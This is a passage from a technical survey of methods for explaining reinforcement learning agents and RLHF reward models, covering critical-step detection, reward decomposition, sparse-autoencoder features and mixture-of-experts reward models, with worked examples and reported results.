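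Someone who already has a trained agent may not want to retrain it on new rewards. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, instead fit a separate model to recordings of the agent, and they need only its observations, actions and rewards. The model turns each step into a single number $f_t$, taking into account how steps and whole episodes resemble each other, and predicts the final reward as a weighted sum:

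$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

The weights $w_t$ are the explanation. In the basic version they are the same for every episode, so the explanation might be that step 2 matters most. That suits the key-and-door task, where the key always comes at step 2, but not a game whose decisive moment can come at any time. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues also look for steps that vary closely with the important ones, or use another network to set the weights.

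The EDGE paper reports a user study in which EDGE did better than other types of explanation at helping people pick out good policies and diagnose failures. The main experiments with RUDDER and LaRe measured only how well agents learned.

EDGE finds steps that predict the outcome, which may not be the steps that cause it. An agent walking down the corridor with the key will probably open the door, so the model could give that step a large weight. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) intervenes on the agent instead. It trains a second network, the mask, which takes each state as input and determines whether the agent acts as usual or takes a random action. The mask must force random actions at a minimum share of steps while keeping the agent's expected total reward as close as possible to the original. The critical steps are those where the mask lets the agent act as usual.

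In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball travels towards its opponent, but a random move just before the ball arrives is likely to lose the point. The mask should therefore block the agent's chosen action in the first case but not in the second. A developer can check whether a moment is critical by running the agent with and without its own action at that moment, so the mask's output is easier to verify than a weight in EDGE's model. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, including StarCraft II and Connect 4, and report that it identified critical steps more accurately than earlier methods. They also criticise EDGE for working poorly on long episodes and for needing a new model for each new episode.

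More than one mask may preserve the total reward. Suppose there is a spare key in the corridor, and the agent picks it up if it still needs a key. The mask can then force a random action at the table or in the corridor without lowering the reward, but not at both. Two training runs could therefore mark different steps as critical and preserve the reward equally well.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AIRS, which estimates how much each state contributed to the final reward in one chosen episode. Saulières describes a method for video that hides as many frames as possible while leaving enough for a second network to predict the return. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask's importance scores to help agents whose training has stalled.

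All of these methods look for the steps that mattered for the reward. History explanation based on predicates (HXP), which *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) compares with EDGE, can look for the actions that mattered for any condition that holds at the end of a sequence. For the robot at the fork, the condition could be "the robot fell", even if the reward function has no entry for a fall. HXP scores an action by comparing its possible outcomes with those of the alternatives. This requires an exact model of how the environment responds to every action, which is realistic for a board game but rarely for a physical robot.

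### Parts that an agent can collect separately

Knowing when a reward was earned is different from knowing what it was for. Grimm and Singh learn a split into kinds, and they avoid arbitrary splits by setting two criteria. An agent that pursues one part should collect as little as possible of the others, and no part should be zero everywhere. Their score combines the two:

$$J = \sum_i U_i^{\pi_i} - \sum_{i \ne j} U_i^{\pi_j}$$

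Here $\pi_j$ is the best policy for collecting part $j$, and $U_i^{\pi_j}$ is how much of part $i$ that policy collects. Suppose an agent can open one of two chests, each worth 10 points, and the reward is to have two parts:

| Split | Collected of the part pursued | Collected of the other part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chest per part | 10 + 10 | 0 + 0 | 20 |
| Half of each chest in each part | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 0 |
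| Both chests in part 1 | 10 + 0 | 0 + 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the policy for part 2 has nothing to collect and opens either chest, which earns 10 points of part 1. The score rules out the equal split and the split with an empty part.

The method doesn't always find a single best split. Grimm and Singh tested it on a square grid with a reward in each corner. When it split the reward into two parts, each part covered the corners in one half of the grid. Turning the grid by 90 degrees changes a left-right split into a top-bottom split, so the two must score the same, and which one the agent's owner sees depends on chance.

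Training can also miss the best split. In one run with four parts, all four corners were in the same part, and in another, three corners shared a part. In a third run, each corner had its own part. Grimm and Singh picked these runs to illustrate the problem, then changed the weighting of the score to make such failures less common. For their experiments, they trained four splits each time and kept the one with the highest score. They don't report how often separate runs agree, which someone relying on the parts as explanations would need to know.

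The parts have no names either. On three Atari games, the method assigned nearly every reward to just one of the parts, and different parts mostly covered rewards in different regions of the screen. Someone can inspect a part and label it "lower left". But a Pacman player thinks in terms of dots and ghosts, which appear all over the maze, and would learn little more from an explanation such as "it went there for the lower-left reward" than from watching the agent move.

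The method can do very little with a terminal reward. It gives each part a share of the reward in each state, so every part is 0 wherever the reward is 0. If the robot at the fork had several doors to reach, the method could sort successes by door, but no part could represent the stairs.

### Tying each part to features of the image

Another approach requires each part to depend on a different, small portion of what the agent sees. RD² (Lin et al., 2020) learns the component rewards during training and limits how much information each one uses. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* builds on this idea and shows which portion each part uses. For each part, it learns a mask that keeps some features of the state and hides the rest. The kept features must predict that part's reward, and the predictions must add up to the total reward. Further training terms keep the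 masks small, discourage overlap and make them exclude irrelevant features such as the scoreboard.

In the Atari game Gopher, the agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. A version called R-Mask learned two parts from the total reward alone, and its masks highlighted the farmer and the gopher. A comparison model without masks, also trained only on the total, highlighted a passing bird. Explicitly requiring small, separate portions therefore changed what the model highlighted. The researchers still had to inspect the result by hand to identify the gopher reward.

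They also measured fidelity, which here means how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked features as from the full state:

| Game | Without the terms for small, separate masks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 79.9% | 84.6% |
| Ms. Pacman | 88.2% | 65.8% |

In Ms. Pacman, the terms meant to make the parts easier to tell apart lower the agreement between actions by more than 22 percentage points. The game's rewards depend on one another, because Pacman can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. A mask that shows the ghosts but not the pill leaves out information the agent needs. The agreement figures vary by less than one percentage point, but they don't show whether repeated training finds the same parts.

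A second version, Q-Mask, makes the agent choose its actions from the masked features, so the masks would directly affect its decisions. In this version, the game supplies the component rewards. The researchers leave learning the split and the policy together to future work, because poor features make it hard to learn a good policy, and a poor policy produces uninformative episodes from which to learn the features. They also expect that with only one reward, the main difficulty will be giving the learned features any meaning.

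### Structure that makes a reward learnable

In *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) study which properties of a reward let an agent learn it from little data. They represent the reward function as a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10,000 entries. If every entry is the product of one number for its state and one for its action, 1,010 numbers determine the whole table. A table has rank $r$ if it is the sum of $r$ such tables and no fewer. If the rank is low, an agent can infer many rewards it has never seen.

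Their method fills in the missing entries by assuming that the table is close to low-rank, apart from a few exceptional entries. It gives more weight to observations from states and actions that the agent rarely tries. When an estimate is uncertain, the method ignores it and encourages exploration. On 26 Atari games, its average score relative to humans was 1.42, compared with 1.25 for the established method DrQ-v2. It did not help on a simulated humanoid, whose reward they describe as high-rank.

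They also prove that without any structure, the number of samples an agent needs grows in proportion to $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/p$, the number of entries in the table divided by the probability of observing a reward after an action. This theorem concerns rewards that the agent seldom sees, not rewards that are mostly zero. A chess program, for example, sees its reward after every move, but that reward is always 0 until the game ends. Filling in a table also works badly when the agent has never reached the only nonzero entry, since the other entries contain no information about it.

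A low-rank reward looks like a ready-made decomposition, because it is a sum of a few simple parts. But for two parts,

$$u_1(s)\,v_1(a) + u_2(s)\,v_2(a) = \big(u_1(s)+u_2(s)\big)\,v_1(a) + u_2(s)\,\big(v_2(a)-v_1(a)\big)$$

The two sides give the same reward for every state and action and have the same rank, but both parts have changed. If a developer had labelled $u_1(s)\,v_1(a)$ "progress", the label would not fit its replacement.

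## Rewards learned from human judgements

The methods so far all start from a reward that the environment supplies. For a goal such as giving helpful answers, developers of language models instead use the score from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From choices to scores

A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, the reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

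$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the responses score 2.0 and 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the first has a 69% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If people picked the first response 80% of the time, training would move the difference towards 1.39, where the formula gives 80%.

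When a reward model is trained on people's choices between two responses, only the difference between the responses' scores matters. Scores of 2.0 and 1.2 fit the same choices as well as 12.0 and 11.2 do. A user can therefore ask why one response scored higher than another to the same prompt, but there is no point in asking why it scored 2.0.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The language model is the policy, one response is an episode, and the score is a terminal reward, given only when the response is complete. The penalty is easy to report as a separate component, but the score still has no parts. Explaining the score would also cover only what the policy was rewarded for, which may differ from what it learned to pursue.

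### Different reasons, same choices

A person's choice between responses records which one they preferred but not why. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that someone may prefer a response because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite, shorter or closer to what they expected. The reward model gets the same signal in each case.

Comparisons can still reveal the reasons if the data separate them. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, $r = w_A A + w_L L$, and in every training comparison the more accurate response is also the longer one, ahead by one unit on both. The difference in score is then $w_A + w_L$, so the data can determine the sum of the weights but not the weights themselves. These four weightings all add up to 3:

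| Weight for accuracy | Weight for length | Chance that an accurate, long response beats an inaccurate, short one | Chance that an accurate, short response beats an inaccurate, long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | −1 | 95% | 99% |

The weightings agree in the third column, which covers the kind of comparison in the training data, but disagree completely in the last column. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable, because more comparisons of the kind in the training data would not help to choose between them, however many people took part.

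Training still has to choose one weighting. A common penalty on large weights would select 1.5 and 1.5, because these have the smallest sum of squares. A chart of the score would then give length half the credit only because of the penalty. Finding out what people care about requires comparisons in which the shorter response is the accurate one.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a formatting difference between preferred and rejected responses in the published code of an earlier method, LoRe. The code formatted each preferred response as ordinary text but left brackets and quotation marks around each rejected one. A model trained on this data picked the preferred response about 98% of the time, even in held-out comparisons, but its accuracy fell to about 59% once both responses had the same format. The held-out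 comparisons had the same formatting difference, so testing on them had not revealed that the model was relying on it.

The qualities people would like to name also overlap. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of texts that differed in one of eleven qualities, such as fluency or helpfulness, and measured how each difference appeared in a reward model's internal representation. The eleven qualities amounted to only about three and a half independent directions, and the directions for safety and values nearly coincided. When two qualities are represented almost identically, it is hard to tell which one raised a score.

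### When people disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that a single score can represent everyone's preferences. Suppose 60% of people always choose the shorter of two answers and 40% always choose the longer one. The best single reward model scores the shorter answer 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60% probability that it is chosen. The difference would be the same if every person chose the shorter answer 60% of the time. If people were evenly split, the difference would be 0. It would then be accurate to explain that length doesn't affect the model's reward, even though every person chooses by length.

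Zhou and colleagues add that disagreement between raters can come from differences in expertise, culture or professional norms, not just from noise. An average label discards that information, and collecting more choices makes the average more precise but doesn't recover the lost information.

### Rating each attribute separately

One way to make a learned reward readable is to have raters score each response on named attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The reward model learns a separate output for each attribute and combines the outputs into a weighted sum. Because the score again has named components, it can be shown in the kind of reward chart used in earlier examples.

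The ratings define what each output should measure, but not how much it should count. If accurate responses are always long, their accuracy and length ratings will rise together, and choices between them still can't determine the two weights. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) also object that ratings on several scales cost more than simple choices and vary more between raters. They add that the individual outputs remain opaque, so a user may learn that a response scored low on helpfulness but not what in the text lowered the score.

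Zhang and colleagues list results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better response. Two models with named attributes, ArmoRM and QRM, scored 66.5 and 70.7, against 71.8 for Skywork, a conventional model of the same size. The models also differ in their training data, so the gap doesn't measure how much named attributes lower the score.

A fixed list of attributes can also leave out what a particular user wants. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt several reward models to preferences such as humour or scientific rigour, with 50 example choices for each. ArmoRM improved by only 0.63 percentage points, to 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. On humour it stayed at 14.3%. One likely reason is that no reweighting of its learned attributes produces a preference for funny answers.

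### Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

Other researchers look for readable features that the model has already learned. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activations as a long list of features, almost all of them zero. It learns by reconstructing the original activations from the few nonzero features. If a feature responds to one recognisable kind of text, a person can name it.

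Zhang and colleagues build such an autoencoder into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, first trains the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of general text, using activations from the middle of a Llama 3 language model. They then remove all the later layers and compute the score directly from the feature activations $z_i$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

In the largest version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any one response. The difference in reward between two responses is a sum of terms $w_i\big(z_i(y_1) - z_i(y_2)\big)$, so it has the same form as a reward difference explanation. The sum is exact, so the only uncertainty is whether the features' names describe them correctly.

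GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and then named the feature. It labelled one feature that raises the score as ethical considerations, but one of that feature's three sample passages is just a polite offer to answer further questions. It labelled another feature, which lowers the score, as derogatory and offensive, though the samples include a mild joke about sausages and advice to live frugally under an alias. These features may well respond to something consistent, but the labels describe it loosely.

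Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most strongly associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in another dataset. Scores rose for safe responses to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for the rest. This is useful evidence that the association carries over to new data. However, part of the result is guaranteed, because changing a weight can't affect a response in which the feature is inactive. The test also can't distinguish a feature for safety from one for phrases common in refusals, and the thousands of other feature names remain untested.

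Reports of SARM's accuracy conflict. Zhang and colleagues measured 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than both Skywork and GPT-4.1, which scored 72.3. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size reduced SARM's score to 68.4, so the features themselves contributed. But when Wang and colleagues ran SARM on a collection of 700,000 choices, its accuracy was 75.7%, against 83.5% for a model with a single ordinary score. They also found an average correlation of only 0.09 between each feature's activity and its written description, so the descriptions were almost useless for predicting when the features would be active. Wang and colleagues were comparing SARM with their own method, and they used different base models and data from the original tests.

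*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses autoencoders that others have trained. It compares how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses, then selects the 128 features that lean most towards preferred responses and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. It measures how strongly a response's representation points along each of these features' 256 directions and feeds the measurements into a small network that outputs the score. Training it changes less than 1% as many parameters as training an ordinary reward model.

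The following accuracies suggest that the choice of features matters little:

| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The full representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within three points of the selected ones, presumably because a few hundred measurements in any directions preserve much of what the representation contains. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the reasons behind people's choices. When Liu and colleagues filtered training data for a language model, the selected directions gave better results than the full representation on all three tasks, by between 0.3 and 1.2 points. They measured performance but didn't check what the directions mean. The small network also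 mixes its 256 inputs, so its score, unlike SARM's, isn't a sum of their contributions.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use an autoencoder to study a finished reward model without changing it. They trained reward models on about 102,000 choices related to safety and looked for features that were more active on one side of the comparisons. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the total activations of feature $i$ in the preferred and rejected responses, its contrast is

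$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average total activation of a feature, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. With totals of 30 and 90 and $C = 40$, the contrast is −0.375, so the feature leans towards rejected responses. GPT-4o then rated the features with the strongest contrasts for their relevance to safety, and 32 of them made the final list.

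People and GPT-4o gave identical ratings to more than 80% of 500 randomly chosen features, and their ratings never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. This agreement shows that GPT-4o reads the sample passages much as people do, but not that its descriptions fit the features' roles in the model. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that promotes harm, yet the feature's contrast was +0.59, meaning it was more active in the preferred responses. Perhaps it responds to refusals that mention the harmful request.

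Shi and colleagues tested the features by changing the training data. They used the 32 features to score every comparison, removed the 4% with the lowest scores, and trained new reward models on the rest. These are the resulting safety scores on the original RewardBench:

| Model | All the data | 4% removed at random | 4% removed using the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
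| 3 billion parameters | 94.9 | 94.3 | 96.5 |

The scores for ordinary chat also rose slightly. In a second test, corrupting comparisons selected using the features lowered safety scores but left chat scores largely intact. The 32 features together can therefore be used to find comparisons that matter for safety. The tests don't check whether any single feature's name is accurate, and they change the data rather than the features inside the reward model.

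### A separate expert for each kind of prompt

A mixture of experts is a reward model with several scoring heads, called experts, and a router that decides from the prompt how much each one counts:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k$ is the score from expert $k$, and the weights $\pi_k(x)$ add up to 1. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training does not make the experts specialise in different reasons for preferring a response, although in principle they could. The router gave every expert nearly the same weight, and the experts scored responses in similar ways.

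They kept the architecture and added three terms to the training objective. The first rewards the router for using few experts on each prompt, the second for using all of them across many prompts, and the third penalises experts whose score differences are correlated. They tested this on Reddit posts from four broad categories, without telling the model which post belonged to which category:

| | Ordinary training | With the three terms |
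|---|---|---|
| Share of an expert's top 50 prompts that fit its main category | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Categories with at least one expert | 67% | 100% |
| An expert's lead over the average expert in its category | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Accuracy of the whole model | 72.9% | 70.2% |

A model with one ordinary score reached 70.7%, so the readable mixture lost the advantage that ordinary mixtures had over a single score. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the two broadest categories, where the router often failed to give the most weight to the best expert. The drop was smaller on the larger collection of 700,000 choices, where the readable mixture reached 83.8%, compared with 84.8% for the ordinary mixture and 83.5% for the single score.

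Wang and colleagues also tested the experts' names by changing the experts' weights. They used a dataset with 40 attributes, such as clarity and creativity, in which people's preferences reverse depending on which attribute matters. During training, each prompt stated the attribute. Afterwards, they removed this statement and increased the weight of the expert whose top prompts had most often mentioned that attribute. Putting all the weight on that expert corrected more than 60% of the model's wrong choices and made few right ones wrong. Increasing the weight of a random expert also changed many choices, but the matching expert did better. The model had only ten experts for the 40 attributes, so a single expert must often have stood for several.

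The same structure made the model easier to adapt. When Wang and colleagues retrained only the router on 50 choices for each new preference, average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. With ordinary experts it rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%.

On the larger dataset, though, the experts' descriptions were of prompts, such as requests for a summary or competition mathematics problems. A user who learns that the mathematics expert scored two answers still doesn't know why one of them won. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by nearly the same team, addresses this by measuring how much each expert contributed to the difference between two responses:

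$$\Delta c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big]$$

On a programming question, for example, a code expert might have a weight of 0.8 and a tone expert a weight of 0.2. The code expert scores two answers 1.0 and 0.9, and the tone expert scores them 2.0 and 0.5.

| Expert | Weight | Difference in the expert's scores | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

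Nearly four fifths of the first answer's lead came from tone, although the weights suggest that it won because of its code. The contributions add up to the difference in the total score, so this breakdown is also a reward difference explanation. To name an expert, the method takes the ten comparisons with that expert's largest contributions and prompts a language model to describe what the favoured responses have in common.

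On the Reddit data, these descriptions correlated with the experts' behaviour at 0.42, compared with 0.34 for descriptions based on routing weights. Five human raters also found the selected examples more coherent. The new training objective, which applies the three terms to contributions instead of routing weights, reduced accuracy from 70.4% to 68.6%.

The intervention here was to remove an expert and see whether the model's choice changed. In one comparison, the researchers applied three ways of selecting an expert's most typical examples to the same trained model:

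| Examples selected by | Expert and full model agree | Removing the expert changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Difference in the expert's scores | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Contributions give the highest agreement, but this is almost automatic because an expert with a large contribution pulls the total towards its own choice. On the removal test, routing weights did slightly better than contributions. The formula shows that a routing weight can't explain a difference between two responses, but the experiment gives weaker support to the idea that contributions identify the experts the choice depends on. The model made the same choice without the expert more than 90% of the time, whichever method selected the examples, so the other experts usually favoured the same response.

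### Separating shared and individual preferences

The experts divide up prompts, but two people can disagree about the same prompt. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), which Eldagla and colleagues developed, gives each person a separate reward made from a common part and an individual part. The reward for person $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a fixed reward model's internal representation of the prompt and response, and the columns of $V$ are a few directions in that space. Everyone shares the weights $\bar w$, and $\delta_u$ is person $u$'s deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a single reward for the whole population, so a developer can measure how much the individual deviations add.

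As with a low-rank reward table, the columns of $V$ can change without affecting any score if the weights change to match. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the combined directions, $V\bar w$ for the population and $V(\bar w + \delta_u)$ for each person, which the data and the training penalties determine.

The first check of the method used 60 simulated people with known and often opposite preferences. In one test, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while each person's own fitted direction predicted 91%. Across four runs, a person's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than somebody else's.

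That advantage was about zero with real people. The researchers used two datasets built to preserve disagreement: PRISM, with 1,029 people, and a subset of Community Alignment, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, RBD was 3 points more accurate than the reward model it started from, but the whole gain came from the shared direction. Removing the individual parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For people new to the model, fitting an individual part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

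People in these datasets may still have stable individual preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement in PRISM, with two groups favouring opposite directions, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find a strong disagreement with that amount of data, but it might miss a weaker one. It also gives each person one fixed direction for all prompts, which may not fit someone who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine. Even among the simulated people, it matched only about half to their own direction.

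The researchers then tried to name the shared direction by comparing it with their eleven directions for qualities such as fluency and confidence. They measured the match by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Seven qualities matched better than chance, with cosines of roughly 0.03 to 0.08 in absolute value. Such small values can be statistically significant because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

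The names depended on which language model wrote the sample texts. When a different model followed the same instructions, the directions derived from its texts for six qualities had an average cosine of only 0.67 with the originals. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so a response that counted as more repetitive by one measure would tend to count as less repetitive by the other. Both sets of texts looked correct to the researchers. They tested the names only by comparing directions, and did not check, for example, whether making a response more fluent raised its score.

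The shared direction is also a real example of different weightings that fit similar choices. On Community Alignment, it was almost perpendicular to the original reward model's direction, with a cosine of 0.05, yet their scores had a correlation of 0.75. This can happen when responses vary mostly along a few directions that affect both scores. The two had only about 2% of their top autoencoder features in common, so two reward models can rank responses similarly even when an analysis of their internal features gives almost entirely different explanations.

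### Tracing a response to past comparisons

We can also explain a response without naming parts of the reward, by finding the human choices that led to it. Liu and colleagues do this for bad responses in their paper on explainable RLHF. They reason that a trained language model gives a bad response because the reward model scored it highly, and that the reward model learned to do so from particular comparisons.

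The last layer of a reward model is usually linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the internal features $\phi(x,y)$. Each training comparison $i$ has a feature difference $d_i$, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Training makes the scores of these differences high. The method looks for comparisons whose differences average to the features of the bad response:

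$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y) = \sum_i \omega_i d_i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

The bad response's score is then the same weighted average of the score differences in those comparisons. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and score differences of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the response scores 1.4, and the first comparison accounts for 1.0 of that. Many sets of comparisons may give the same average, so the method adds comparisons one at a time, nearest first, until an average matches exactly. If no average of the whole training set does, the method explains the closest point that an average can reach.

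One weakness is that the equation matches the features of a single response to score differences between paired responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, only score differences between responses to the same prompt have meaning, so a high score for one response doesn't by itself show that the reward model favoured it over the alternatives.

To test the explanations, Liu and colleagues reversed the reward model's training on the comparisons they had found. They then used the new scores to retrain the language model on the prompts it had answered badly, while keeping its behaviour on other prompts close to the original. In dialogue and summarisation tests with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, the new responses to those prompts beat the old ones 69% to 81% of the time, as judged by reward models and GPT-4. Across all the prompts set aside for the procedure, including those the original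 model had answered well, the new responses won 62% to 79% of the time.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful. The procedure does intervene on the supposed causes, which most work on naming features has not done. But it also gives the language model extra training on the prompts where the model had failed. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen comparisons would show how much of the improvement depends on finding the right ones.

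The explanation doesn't make the reward model less accurate, because it leaves the model unchanged until someone decides to correct it. A developer who finds a mislabelled comparison can fix it without knowing what any internal feature means. A user who wants a reason has to infer it from the listed comparisons, which isn't always possible. If every comparison favours an answer that is both longer and more accurate, the user can't tell whether length or accuracy mattered.

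## Explaining by expected outcomes and by examples of behaviour

Several methods explain an agent by describing what an action will lead to or by showing examples of what the agent does. For example, a robot rewarded only for reaching a door has no reward component for the stairs, but a program can predict that it will fall on them, and a person can watch the fall on video.

### Influence predictors

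Alabdulkarim and colleagues stay closest to reward decomposition. They generate explanations such as "going up leads past the stairs" with influence predictors, networks that learn alongside the agent how strongly each source of reward affects each state. Each class of reward has its own predictor, with the training target

$$U_c(s,a) = |r^c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

Here $r^c$ is the reward of class $c$ that the agent has just received. The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so a high value means a strong influence, whether good or bad. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but do not affect its actions.

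To answer "why not up?", the system simulates the agent twice, once acting normally and once forced to move up first. It averages each predictor's values along each route and finds which route has the higher average. A template then turns the result into a sentence.

Suppose touching a dangerous object loses the agent 1 point and ends the episode, and the predictor has a discount factor of 0.5, as in the first experiment. The correct influence is 1 on a square next to the object, 0.5 two moves away and 0.25 three moves away. An upper route whose squares are 2, 1 and 2 moves from the object has an average influence of 0.67. A lower route that stays at least four moves away has an average of at most 0.125. The user would conclude from these averages that going up leads through a dangerous region.

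These values measure only how close the danger is. Each predictor computes its value as if the agent will take the best action for that predictor's own class. HRA has the same flaw. The absolute value makes this worse for a penalty, because the predictor then computes its value as if the agent will walk straight into the object. If moves never fail, the agent can pass the object without penalty and may have moved down for some other reason, but the explanation would still mention the danger.

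The user study used MiniGrid, a simple grid world. In each of three rounds, the 81 participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down on a map with coloured objects, some of them dangerous. In the first round, the researchers chose which objects were dangerous only after each participant had answered, so that every first prediction was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and the same objects stayed dangerous in the next two rounds.

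| Explanation | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| From influence predictors | 85.7% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. The lead over the Q-value group was 18 of 21 people against 14 of 21. The test also suited the method, because participants had to work out which objects were dangerous, and the explanation named them.

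To test faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used the predictors to choose actions, adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time, compared with 76% for a classifier trained on the same values. In critical states, where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, the sum matched 83% of the time. Some of this improvement may come from states where the right move is obvious, since the goal predictor alone matched every action once its value reached 0.2.

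A second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which the agent had to gather materials and build tools to reach a diamond. Fifteen predictors tracked achievements such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. Each predictor's value rose until the agent completed the achievement and then dropped, so a chart of the values shows the order of the agent's subgoals. These predictors learned the values of the actions the agent actually took, which avoids HRA's flaw.

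Over nine test runs, the combined predictions differed from the agent's own value estimates by 3.13% on average. Accurate component values for a single policy must add up to its total value, so the match is a good sign but a weak test of the individual predictors. The diamond was worth 50 points and every other achievement at most 1. At a total value of 40, an error of 3.13% is about 1.25 points, so a completely wrong prediction for wood could go unnoticed. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report no user study in Crafter.

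In both experiments, the designers named the classes of reward in advance. Like reward decomposition, influence predictors therefore work for sparse rewards but not for non-decomposable ones.

### Where the agent expects to go

Yau and colleagues, who proved that an agent's expected future can't in general be recovered from its Q-values, propose recording it during training. Their agent learns a belief map $H(s,a)$ for each action in each state. The map contains the expected number of future visits to every state and action, with later visits counting for less. After each move, the agent updates it by

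$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with visits in place of rewards. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward for that state and action, then summing, gives the Q-value. If the agent stores its values in tables that start at zero, the equation holds throughout training because both tables go through the same updates.

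Like reward decomposition, the equation writes the Q-value as a sum, but it divides the value by place, not by the reason for the reward. It therefore works for a reward that has no meaningful parts. For the robot at the fork, these are the expected visits without discounting:

| Action | Beside the stairs | Fallen | At a locked door | Through the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, with a fall one time in four | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
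| Up, with the door locked one time in four | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two versions of "up" have the same Q-value and the same chance of success, but the map shows that a fence would help in one and a key in the other. The map can show this only if "fallen" and "at a locked door" are separate states. For their blackjack agent, Yau and colleagues added four states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

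With a terminal reward, agreement with the Q-value is a weak check on the map. Only the door has a nonzero reward, so the entries for the stairs are multiplied by zero and could be wrong without affecting the total. The better reason to trust them is that the agent learned the map and the Q-values from the same experience. With neural networks, even the exact agreement is lost, because the networks start with random weights. Yau and colleagues warn that a mistaken account of what the agent intended could lead someone to make a harmful correction.

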